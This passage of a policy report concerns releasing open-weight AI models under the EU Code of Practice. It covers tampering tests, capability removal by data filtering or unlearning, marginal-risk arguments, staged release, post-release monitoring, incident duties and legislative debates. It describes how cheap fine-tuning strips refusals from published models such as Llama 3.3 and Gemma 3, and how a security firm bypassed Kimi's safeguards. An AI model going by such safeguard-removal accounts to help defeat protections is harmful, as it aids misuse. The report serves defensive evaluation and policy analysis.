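If the removal withstands tampering, the developer can publish a model whose original version would have been far over the limit. The tampering tests are the main evidence, and the score of 31 adds very little. After €25,000 of tampering the model is still four points under the limit, but an attacker with more money might close that gap, so the developer has to explain why nobody in its misuse scenarios would spend more. It also has to allow for attacks becoming cheaper. If the cost of a given attack halves every year, €25,000 will buy as much in three years as €200,000 buys today. A developer that wants its claim to last that long should test with €200,000 now.

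NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of an earlier US government report on open weights, suggests weakening a model's dangerous abilities before release but acknowledges a limited understanding of how well different safeguards work. Later tests suggest that a developer will find it easier to show that a removal holds if it was done by filtering the training data well than if it was done by changing the model after training.

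The model whose capability removal fails also scores 31 as published, so anyone testing it through an API would think it just as safe. A €500 attack raises its score to 63. The developer has to withhold the weights, improve the safeguards and repeat the whole risk assessment. The developer could strengthen the unlearning, retrain on filtered data for about €27 million, or publish a smaller model that passes. It could also offer the model through an API, where filters and monitoring still work, but that needs its own assessment. A score of 55 after tampering would have led to the same result, because it is under the limit but inside the safety margin.

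All of this concerns only biology, and filtering out virology papers does not reduce the risk from a model that is too good at hacking. The developer must repeat the exercise for cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, then judge the overall risk.

### The Model Report

A signatory must explain its decision to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, provided that an interim version gives the reasons for release. This delay is tolerable for an API because the company can switch it off, but thousands of people could download open weights before officials read about a serious weakness. A developer who relies on removal would be wise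 to send the AI Office a draft before publishing the weights, although the Code doesn't require one.

The report needs a detailed justification, including the safety margin. For the model whose removal holds, the developer would explain why €25,000 is a realistic budget and why a ten-point margin is enough. If repeated runs of the same attack differed by up to six points, for example, the margin would cover that variation and leave four points for attacks nobody has thought of.

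The developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Useful conditions are specific enough for somebody to notice when they occur:

- a published method restores a score above 50 for less than €25,000;
- somebody posts a cleaned collection of hazardous text, which saves attackers their most difficult work;
- a popular search tool supplies the missing knowledge reliably enough for a novice to use it.

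A developer who writes only that it will reconsider "if new evidence emerges" has given officials nothing to check.

Another part compares the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the fully elicited model. Companies can do this for closed models too, and Meta says it evaluated Muse Spark, its leading model family, before and after applying protections. For an open-weight release, the developer should give the model's scores before removal (72 in the example), as published (31) and after tampering (46). Without the score after tampering, officials would know that the removal had an effect but not whether it lasts.

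The developer must supply all relevant results, explain how it elicited the model's abilities, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let an official see whether a model with a low score tried to answer and got it wrong, refused, or produced gibberish. Only the first of these suggests that the model might lack the knowledge.

The report must also describe the limitations of every safeguard. A developer who filtered its data might have to admit that the classifier worked only in English, that the model can still use hazardous papers a user gives it, and that the filter did not cover hacking. A developer who used unlearning should report how it affected the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

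Outside evaluators must normally also test the model. They need expertise in the risk and good information security, and they must not depend financially on the developer. The report should include any findings they have made available. A developer that searches early but can't find suitable evaluators may go ahead without them, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty, and in the example a margin of four points would probably not be enough.

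Outside involvement can be much narrower than it sounds. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether malicious fine-tuning could make gpt-oss highly dangerous. The review focused mainly on the method and covered biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. Such a review can expose a badly designed test, but the Code calls for outsiders to run evaluations themselves.

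### Which version has the fewest safety mitigations?

The European Commission's Code says evaluators should have access to the version of a model "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". That means a version without refusal training, if the developer used it. If the developer used unlearning, it means the original model with the hazardous knowledge intact, which the developer has to share under tight security.

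A model trained on filtered data has no such original. The more natural reading of the Code is that evaluators should get the filtered model without its refusals or any other later safeguards, rather than an unfiltered twin. One could argue for a twin because filtering counts as a safety mitigation in the Code and, under the glossary, versions of one model can have different mitigations. But a twin is a separate model with its own weights, and the Code's requirement to give access to a version does not require developers to spend €27 million creating one.

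That reading also fits the threat, since attackers will start from the published weights and can't download a twin that nobody has trained. But they can try to put the missing knowledge back, and the developer can test what would happen because it still has the documents it removed. If the filter took out 1% of the 20 trillion tokens, training the finished model on all the removed text would take about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 67,000 chip-hours, and cost some €270,000. Using only the most hazardous documents would cost less. This is a harsh test because real attackers would first have to find the text, so a model that stayed below 50 would have passed something close to the worst case. Wallace and colleagues did not include this test when they examined gpt-oss.

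Small versions of the model trained on unfiltered data are still worth training. If the developer had filtered its data, it would have had to estimate the 72 in the table from these small models.

### Marginal risk

Developers often defend an open release by saying that its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do, is low. They argue that withholding a model protects nobody if anyone can download an equally capable one.

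Meta made a similar argument in August 2026 when it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark. The model card on Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* page compares Muse Glimmer with two open-weight models of similar size and a larger one, Kimi K3. Three of the card's six biology and chemistry tests show the pattern.

| | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
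|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Muse Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on all six tests, and Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was unlikely to make new threats possible. Meta also ran tests based on the obstacles real attackers face, and rated the chemical and biological risk "moderate or lower". The model scored 86.5% on the biology questions, so Meta had evidently not removed that sort of knowledge, and its case for release didn't depend on removal.

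This argument is reasonable but limited. If a stronger model is already public and people can remove its safeguards just as easily, a weaker one probably adds little. But the card gives no scores for a version of Muse Glimmer fine-tuned on hazardous material. Comparing untampered models can also mislead if one was trained on filtered data and the other was only trained to refuse hazardous requests.

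Risk also depends on whether a model can run privately. Meta compressed Muse Glimmer to under 20 GB so that it would run on a good home computer with no network connection. Someone using a much larger model might have to rent cloud servers, where the provider could notice them. A slightly weaker model that runs in private could therefore add some risk, even if Kimi K3 beats it on every test.

Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's low risk ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from those of Muse Spark 1.0, a stronger model. However, Muse Spark 1.0 is closed, and its ratings may not cover what attackers could train a smaller open model to do. Meta's framework calls for extra fine-tuning tests of hacking ability when Meta plans to release a model's weights. The framework didn't strictly require any of this work for Muse Glimmer, though, because the model is too weak to meet its definition of "Frontier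 AI".

The larger problem is that each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose the most dangerous open-weight model scores 50 after tampering, and every developer is willing to add up to three points. Four releases could then raise the top score to 62, which is over the example developer's limit. A fixed limit of 50 would have ruled out the first of those releases. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. Under a pure marginal-risk test, the least careful company would set the baseline for everyone.

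One way to stop this drift is to compare each model with a world that has no such models. Meta's own framework does this by counting an outcome as catastrophic only if people can't already bring it about without general-purpose AI. California's law similarly doesn't treat information as already available if it can be found only through other foundation models. On that basis, the availability of Kimi K3 wouldn't justify releasing an equally dangerous model. A developer can still use marginal risk as supporting evidence, particularly for a model well below its risk limit, but shouldn't use it to justify exceeding that limit.

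### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code allows a comparison between models that is stricter than the usual marginal-risk argument. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, and then doesn't have to commission outside evaluations of that risk. If the comparison holds for every systemic risk, the developer can also skip the routine six-monthly updates to its Model Report.

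The reference model must be well known to the developer and acceptably safe, and it must have either gone through the Code's full risk assessment or been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The new model must have no known difference that would materially increase the risk, and it must not create a materially different risk scenario. It must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible errors and minor gains that don't materially add to the risk.

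This comparison works well for a modest update to the developer's own model. If the example developer published its filtered model and then trained a slightly smaller one on the same data, repeating every expensive test would be wasteful. The comparison would fail if the new model used a looser filter, even if both models had the same benchmark scores, because the developer would know that one safeguard was weaker. It could also fail if the new model could search the web and the old one couldn't.

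A rival's open-weight model is harder to use as a reference. The developer can download the weights, but under the Code it should also have all the information it would need for a full assessment, and companies rarely publish their training data or filters. Models from before July 2025 avoid the full assessment, but most new models score higher, so few of them could meet the benchmark condition.

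Successive releases could raise the baseline here too, though more slowly. A developer could compare model B with model A, assess B as acceptable, then use B as the reference for model C. The appendix doesn't expressly require the developer to compare C with A, so several minor gains could add up. Each model must still stay below the developer's risk tier, which limits how far the baseline can rise as long as the tier stays the same. An official could close most of the remaining gap by asking for a comparison with the last model that outsiders fully tested.

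A reference model can lose its status, for example if someone finds an easy way to restore a dangerous capability. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

### Staged release

A developer who is unsure about a model can release it in stages, starting with an API, then giving selected outsiders closer access, and finally publishing the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, this gives the developer a chance to find unexpected uses and change the plan while it still can.

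During the API stage, the developer learns what people ask for, which prompts get past the model's refusals and whether the model has abilities that the tests missed. It learns little about tampering. A few months without signs of serious misuse are also weak evidence of safety, because people planning serious harm have good reason to avoid a service that records their prompts, especially if the developer has announced that they will soon be able to run the model privately.

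At the vetted stage, the developer lets approved researchers fine-tune the model or gives them the weights under contract. The researchers can try to restore the removed capabilities with methods the developer hasn't prepared for, and this is the last stage at which their findings can prevent harm. But a few teams working for a few weeks can't try everything that thousands of people will try over several years. The developer also has to protect the weights throughout this stage, since a single leak would make them public early.

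Publishing the weights finally shows how the safeguards stand up to everyone, but too late to correct the copies already in circulation.

Meta's Muse Spark models have followed a similar path, whether or not Meta planned it as a safety measure. In April 2026, few people could use Muse Spark outside Meta's own products (Fortune, 2026). In July, Meta offered an updated version to outside developers through an API, after concluding that its mitigations reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" (*Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*). In August, it announced that it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 (Fortune, 2026).

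The July rating doesn't automatically apply to the weights, because some of the mitigations behind it may work only on Meta's servers. Meta's framework accounts for this and gives the move from closed to open release as an example of when Meta would update a published risk report. The model may also change before its open release. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) says that Meta planned to release "a version of" Muse Spark. If that version differs from the API version, Meta would need to show which of its earlier findings still apply.

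Staging helps only if the developer decides in advance what would stop the release. The example developer could stop if any vetted team gets the model above 50 for less than €25,000. Without a rule like this, the developer may move from one stage to the next regardless of what the teams find.

### What companies say about modified versions

Özcan and colleagues found no common industry standard for deciding when to publish weights, so much depends on each company's own rules. Meta's rules are unusually explicit about tampering. They commit the company to considering attackers who can change the model through continued training when it releases Frontier AI with open weights. Meta defines Frontier AI partly by capability and partly by a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the example developer's model would not reach.

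The same framework is less clear about which mitigations would withstand such attackers. Its mitigations for chemical and biological risks are refusal training and systems that block dangerous outputs. As an example of acceptable risk, Meta wants the model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test of information relevant to biological weapons, and 40% of the time under typical adversarial attacks. Fine-tuning can remove refusals cheaply, so a dangerous open-weight model that met these figures could still fail Meta's requirement on continued training. The framework sets no score that a model must stay below after such training.

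Meta has also changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release", in the 2025 version of its framework, to "Deploy with mitigations", provided that the mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower. But a model now counts as high-risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whereas previously it had to "uniquely enable" one. More models may therefore be rated high-risk, but Meta can release those whose safeguards it trusts. For open-weight models, the quality of Meta's tampering tests now matters much more.

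| Developer | Rules or practice on testing modified versions |
|---|---|
| Meta | Framework covers continued training before an open release of Frontier AI; Muse Glimmer's card gives no such results |
| OpenAI | Fine-tuned gpt-oss to find its worst-case risk; METR reviewed the method |
| Google | No tampering evaluation in the documentation for Gemma 3 |
| Mistral | In July 2025, only a framework for moderating inputs, without further capability testing |
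| Alibaba and DeepSeek | No tampering evaluation in the documentation for Qwen3 or DeepSeek-R1 |

The entries for Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek come from the survey by Casper and colleagues, and the one for Mistral from Özcan and colleagues. The four companies may have changed their practices since 2025. Mistral and Google have signed the Code, which obliges them to test safeguards under adversarial pressure for any model with systemic risk.

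A good framework also doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it publicly. Özcan and colleagues note that when Meta released Llama 4, it published no assessment of the models against its own framework. Meta has since become more open. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers its evaluations, its security practices for the weights and the process behind its decision to deploy.

### A checklist of evidence

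Before the weights go public, an official can reasonably ask for the following, and a developer who can't supply an item should explain why:

- the risk tier and safety margin, with the date the developer set them and any later changes;
- scores on the same test for the model as published, fully elicited and after tampering;
- the misuse actor the developer had in mind, and what each attack cost in tokens, computation and money;
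- the best result from several kinds of attack, each repeated with different settings;
- for filtered data, a comparison with small unfiltered twins and the result of training the model on the removed documents;
- findings from an outside evaluator who used attacks the developer had not seen;
- for any comparison with a public model, scores for both models after the same tampering;
- the known limits of every safeguard, and the events that would overturn the decision.

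## Monitoring and responsibility after the weights are public

In May 2026 the Financial Times (FT) tested how easily people can strip safeguards from published models. Its account, republished by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, says the FT removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions the original had declined, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. The FT and Alice, an AI safety company, found that an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded room, wrote code for stealing credit card details, and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

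These tests show how little it takes to remove refusals, but they do not show anyone restoring knowledge that a developer had erased. Both models could evidently answer already, and the tampering only stopped them from refusing. The newspaper reported that the models responded but did not say whether an expert had found the answers accurate.

Filtering the training data would leave fewer harmful capabilities for an attacker to uncover, but Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the newspaper that it could also make a model "naive" and unable to recognise malicious purposes. That could be a drawback for a model behind an API, which can refuse requests it recognises as malicious. It matters less for open weights, since an attacker will remove the refusals anyway.

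### Counting the altered models

The creator of one tampering tool gave the Financial Times his own figures for its use. Three news outlets have counted altered models on Hugging Face: NPR (in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*), Stokel-Walker (2026, in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models…*) and CBS News.

| Figure | Who supplied it | What it counts |
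|---|---|---|
| Over 3,500 models, downloaded 13 million times | The tool's creator, to the Financial Times | Models made with his tool since its release in 2025 |
| About 600 in 2024, over 6,000 in May 2026 | WXXI News | Hugging Face models altered by one common method |
| Over 6,500 in July 2026 | Stokel-Walker | Hugging Face models with any of several labels for missing safeguards |
| Over 8,000 by October 2026 | CBS News | Hugging Face search results for the method that WXXI News counted |

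WXXI News and CBS News both counted models described by the same term, so their figures suggest real growth between May and October. Stokel-Walker's count covers more labels and is not directly comparable. The tenfold rise since 2024 comes from WXXI News alone. Nobody appears to have checked the creator's figures, and he benefits if his tool looks popular. If his figures are right, each model was downloaded about 3,700 times on average, but one person can download many models, and many people who download a model never use it for anything harmful.

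There is little evidence of misuse. According to WXXI News, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, and a cybercrime forum user recommended a tampering tool to someone planning scam calls. The report also describes legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Developers cannot tell how common either kind of use is, because the models run on private computers.

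Tampering also happens fast. The tool's creator said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A developer who relies on refusals should therefore not expect to have even a day to watch how people use the model before someone removes them.

### Monitoring without usage logs

Signatories to the European Commission's Code must keep monitoring a model after release to find out whether its risk could have become unacceptable. The Code gives eleven examples of how to do this, most of which work without usage logs. A developer can collect complaints, offer anonymous reporting channels, pay people who find flaws, support outside research, and watch software repositories, public forums, social media and known malware. It can record prompts and responses only on services it runs itself, and if it runs any, it must monitor the model there too.

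Monitoring repositories is most useful when the developer also tests what it finds. The 100-billion-parameter model whose capability removal withstood testing scored 31 on hazardous biology as published and 46 after the best of fifty attacks, and its developer's limit, after the safety margin, was 50. The developer could search the main repositories every week, download the most popular altered copies and give them the same test. A copy that scores 33 has probably lost only its refusals. If a copy scores 52, somebody has found a better attack than the developer's testers did, and the developer has to reconsider its case for release.

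Outside researchers may find such attacks first. The Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. A public download meets this requirement for the published version, but a developer that used unlearning must still arrange secure access to the unpublished original.

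The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. That delay gives the developer of a closed model time to fix the flaw, but no developer can fix copies of weights it has already published, so a description of the attack would be just as useful to an attacker after the delay as before it. The Code allows a longer delay in exceptional cases, for instance if disclosure would materially increase the risk. It would be better to publish the result and the resources the attack required promptly and keep the method confidential, since a long silence would also hide the failure from officials and businesses. Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers do not consistently protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and even put legal or technical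 obstacles in their way.

### Incident reports and renewed assessment

When a serious incident involves a signatory's model, directly or indirectly, the signatory must send the AI Office an initial report. The deadline depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

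Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, or has good reason to suspect it. An open-weight developer may learn this months after the event, from the police or the press. Under the Code, signatories are therefore expected to check police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and downstream modifiers how to report incidents. A full report must explain the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harm. The developer has no record of those inputs if the model ran on a criminal's laptop, but the Code allows it to state what it does not know.

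Signatories must also update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for release. A near miss with a similar model can be enough, or a new test method that shows the original evaluation was wrong. They must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of its approval.

For its most capable models, a signatory normally sends an update at least every six months, but it can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what its surroundings let it do, such as searching the web) have not changed. The fact that published weights never change is a weak argument for always applying this exemption, because new search tools can extend what the same weights can do. A cheaper attack can also undermine the case for release even if nothing about the model has changed, which triggers the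 separate duty to update the report.

Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), providers must assess and mitigate systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, including both its time on the market and its use. This duty has no fixed end, because people may still be using copies of an open-weight model long after its developer has lost interest in it. The developer would be wise to set aside money for monitoring before release, while the model still has a team.

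### What to do about a failure

A developer that learns of a failure should first establish whether the attack removed refusals or restored a capability, and what resources it required. If the model relied only on refusals for safety, the developer should already have assumed that people would remove them. A restored capability is more serious because it contradicts the evidence the developer relied on when it released the model.

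The developer can withdraw the model and ask repositories and cloud companies to remove known copies, but this will not switch off copies on other people's computers, even if a law requires a kill switch. The developer can also publish a repaired version. Businesses that want to comply with the law will probably adopt it, which protects their users from accidents and makes the dangerous version less common, but anyone planning an attack will keep the old one.

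Warning people who can defend against misuse may do more good than repairing the model. If an altered model is good at exploiting one kind of software flaw, the people who maintain the affected software can fix it. If the restored capability concerns pathogens, public health and security agencies need to know which obstacles they can no longer rely on. The Code's examples of mitigations include offering tools that help others reduce a model's risks, and such tools still work after release.

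The developer still has full control over its next release. The same filter or unlearning method may protect several of its models, so if the method fails in one, the developer has reason to retest the others and hold back any it has not yet published.

Developers do not always respond to reports of failures. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a security company, got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce dangerous information about weapons and attacks after a week's work. Mindgard told Moonshot, but neither Mindgard nor CBS News had heard back. Mindgard had bypassed the safeguards without retraining the model, so Moonshot could in principle strengthen its hosted service, but it could not protect copies already downloaded.

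### When a modifier becomes a provider

A downstream modifier is someone who changes a released model and may take on a provider's legal duties by doing so. Under the guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission's FAQ confirms this test and says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

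Training the 100-billion-parameter model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the line is 4 × 10^24. Fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens takes

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) = 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP,

about 22,000 times less. To cross the line, a modifier would have to train the model on some 6.7 trillion tokens, at a cost of about €9 million. The attack costs about €500.

A modifier who does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not. For the 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, a third of the true figure is 9 × 10^23 FLOP, while the fixed threshold is only about 3.3 × 10^22. A developer who keeps its training compute secret can therefore make it harder for honest businesses to adapt its model. Fine-tuning that model on 300 million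 tokens takes 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

The European Commission chose a relative threshold because the same amount of new text takes more computation on a larger model, and it did not want to discourage people from adapting small ones. A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, so does the modified one, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and mitigate that risk. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the threshold and that its approach may change.

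The guidelines justify the line partly on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. But the provider can foresee that people will fine-tune its model for a few hundred euros, so it should account for this in its own risk assessment.

### What the one-third test leaves uncovered

Under the one-third test, someone who restores a removed capability for €500 and posts the result is not a provider. This person doesn't have to evaluate the altered model, report on it or tell anyone what changed. The original provider has all these duties but no control over the altered copy.

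An official could try to close this gap by arguing that the one-third figure is only indicative and that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's capabilities or systemic risk. Restoring knowledge of biological weapons would meet that test. The argument is reasonable, but the FAQ makes it harder to make by tying the exceptional circumstances to the one-third figure. In any case, the Act covers only supply in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who posts a model for free may be outside it.

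A company that builds an altered model into a product is easier for regulators to reach than people who run models at home. Even if it isn't the provider of the model, it may become the provider of an AI system, which has its own duties under the Act. SC Media, citing TechCrunch, describes a company that sells access to open-weight models without their refusals, through a website and an API. The company says it wants to help security teams imitate attackers. It offers customers an optional moderation layer but has not introduced robust identity checks. Such a business could keep records, check its customers and shut down accounts, which would give regulators something to work with.

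Other laws may apply to individuals. Criminal law covers people who use a model to prepare an attack or steal money, but it is less clear that posting a general-purpose model without refusals is itself a crime. A developer could sue for breach of a licence that forbids weapons work or the removal of safeguards, but it would first have to identify the person, and a court order would not retrieve the copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

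### Hosting platforms

Most people get altered models from a few large websites, which, unlike the original developer, can remove copies that others upload. According to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks while thousands of others without safeguards remained. He questions how the company follows its own content policy on uncensored models, and considers this a bigger issue since Nvidia bought the platform. Nvidia publishes open-weight models itself, so it would be setting the rules for altered copies of its own models and its competitors'.

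The software host GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content directly supporting unlawful attacks. It allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits security researchers overall. Under a policy like this, a tampering tool can stay online as long as its creator presents it as a general tool.

Hosts also have trouble finding the models that break their rules. Casper and colleagues cite the number of models, the variety of their designs and the steady flow of new ones. But a simple knowledge test need not be expensive. If testing a model on hazardous biology took one chip-hour at €4, testing 8,000 models would cost €32,000. Adding the heaviest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, at €136 per model, would bring the total to about €1.1 million, and more for large models. A host could reasonably test every altered copy of the most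 capable models and skip the small ones, since a weak model can provide little dangerous knowledge even without refusals.

Hosts have narrower legal duties than developers, who bear the main duties under both the AI Act and the American state laws. In the EU, hosts come under the Digital Services Act, the 2022 law on online intermediaries. They must give people a way to report illegal content, and they can become liable if they know about such content and fail to remove it quickly. They must also tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. But the law does not require them to search everything they store for illegal material.

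These duties depend on whether another law makes the content illegal. Illegality is fairly clear for a model built to produce images of child sexual abuse, but much less clear for a general model that never refuses requests. A host that receives a complaint about such a general model will mostly apply its own policy.

Stricter policies would have some effect, because many people who can download a finished model would not bother to make one. They would also inconvenience security researchers, and they would not stop determined users. The tool's creator told NPR that he was working to keep it available even if platforms take down altered models.

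### Tracing a model's origin

A developer can report an incident involving its model only if someone can identify the model. Casper and colleagues describe three groups of methods that could help. In their survey of popular open-weight models from 2025, no developer reported using any of these methods for safety.

A model watermark is a hidden mark that identifies a model. Some watermarks depend on the software that generates the text, so a user can switch them off. More durable ones are built into the weights, either as a faint pattern in their values or as an unusual behaviour. For instance, a developer might train a model to answer one secret nonsense question with a particular phrase. An investigator who finds an unnamed model on a suspect's computer could ask the question and look for the phrase. But ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, compression or merging two models can make current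 watermarks undetectable, and researchers have no standard test of how well watermarks last.

EU law also requires a different kind of watermark. Providers of generative AI systems must mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, this duty applies from 2 December 2026 to systems on the market before 2 August. These marks may help people recognise a fake picture, but they do not show whether somebody has tampered with a model, and someone running the weights privately may be able to turn them off.

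Model-ancestry tests need no preparation by the developer. They compare two models' weights statistically to judge whether one descends from the other or the two were trained independently. A single comparison takes little compute. Comparing 8,000 models with one another would take about 32 million comparisons, but a developer looking only for descendants of its own model would need 8,000. If people uploaded 2,000 unrelated models a day, even a 1% false-positive rate would give the developer about 20 false alarms to examine daily. The tests are also less reliable for merged models, which have several parents, and for distilled models, which share no weights with their teacher. People can also deliberately make a model's origin harder to detect.

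Proof of training is a way for a developer to show that it trained a model as it claims. The developer uses cryptography to create a record that others can check without seeing the private data. In principle, it could prove that it left certain documents out of the training data, which would help an official who now has to take a filtering claim largely on trust. In practice, this takes too much computation for models with billions of weights trained on trillions of tokens, and existing methods can verify only simple properties of the training. Even a perfect proof that the developer excluded every document on a list would not show that the list was complete, so the official would still need the results of tampering tests.

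## Arguments over making removal a legal condition of release

Officials can ask to see tampering tests, but the EU, China and the American states do not expressly require a developer to pass one before publishing weights. Some people want to make passing a legal requirement. Others would require testing but not a passing result, would regulate the people who use and distribute models, or would leave open weights alone. They disagree most over models like the hypothetical one with 100 billion parameters, in which removal failed. After €25,000 of tampering, it scored 66 on hazardous biology, above its limit of 50.

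| Position | What the developer must do | Can it publish the model that scores 66? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal requirement | Prove that any capability above a threshold stays out of the model under tampering | No |
| Testing requirement | Test the model and disclose the results, using whatever safeguards it likes | Yes, unless officials can block a model that fails |
| Rules on use and distribution | Very little; hosts, sellers and users have most of the duties | Yes |
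| No restrictions | Obey the general law | Yes |

Özcan and colleagues come closest to requiring removal. They propose tiers of release, in which a developer releases a model openly only with credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. They don't insist on removal, but refusal training could hardly provide such evidence for a dangerous open-weight model. They would object that a rule requiring only disclosure lets a developer publish the model that scores 66 as long as it also publishes the score. Businesses could take that score as a warning, but attackers could also use it to choose which model to download.

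People who prefer a testing requirement can answer that a law prescribing a particular removal method might soon be out of date, because no method has a long record of surviving outside attacks. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but rejects exempting them from duties to reduce risk. The law firm Mishcon de Reya likewise wants regulation to focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls instead of openness alone.

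Supporters of regulating use argue that rules should apply to whoever can prevent the harm. *Responsibility follows control* compares AI with driving, where governments set safety standards for cars, require drivers to pass tests, and license bars, so that each rule applies to whoever controls a particular decision. On this view, governments should rarely block a model's release. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse.

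However, somebody who runs a model at home does not need such a firm, and licence terms do little to restrain them. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. The comparison with cars also somewhat supports testing before release, since manufacturers certify their vehicles before anyone drives them.

### What California and Washington considered in 2024

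California's legislature came close to requiring removal when it passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before releasing such a model, developers would have needed to take reasonable care to stop it from causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

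These duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, lightly fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software. The developer's safety protocol had to explain how its tests assessed the risks of modifications after training. Someone who modified a model would have taken over the main duties only if they fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. The heaviest attack in *Deep Ignorance* would take about 7 × 10^20 operations on the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. That is some 40,000 times below the threshold, so the original developer would have had to plan for the attack.

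SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down a model, but the final text limited this duty to copies under their own control. Developers had to foresee tampering but did not have to reverse it. The bill set no number of steps or sum of money that a safeguard had to withstand, so courts would have had to decide what counted as reasonable care.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped the duty of care and relies mostly on publication and reporting.

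In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks, evaluate it against chosen indicators and act if the results warranted it, which could include restricting access to some models. The NTIA wrote its report under an executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

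SB 1047 put the burden of proof on the developer, who had to show that it had been careful enough, while the NTIA's advice put it on the government, which had to show that a restriction was justified. Much of the argument in 2026 is still about who should have this burden.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, reports that American officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models prompted a public campaign. More than 200 startups wrote to the administration on 22 July, according to *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* in The Indian Express. Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories had grown to 235 by early August, when Willison (2026) summarised the exchange in *Open letters about AI development*.

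The signatories' case is partly economic. Businesses and universities can build on an open model without paying frontier prices for every task, and they can switch suppliers without losing what they have built. The companies also make a safety argument. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. They add that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, since people can breach or misuse those too. The companies therefore ask lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and prefer protections tied to demonstrated harms.

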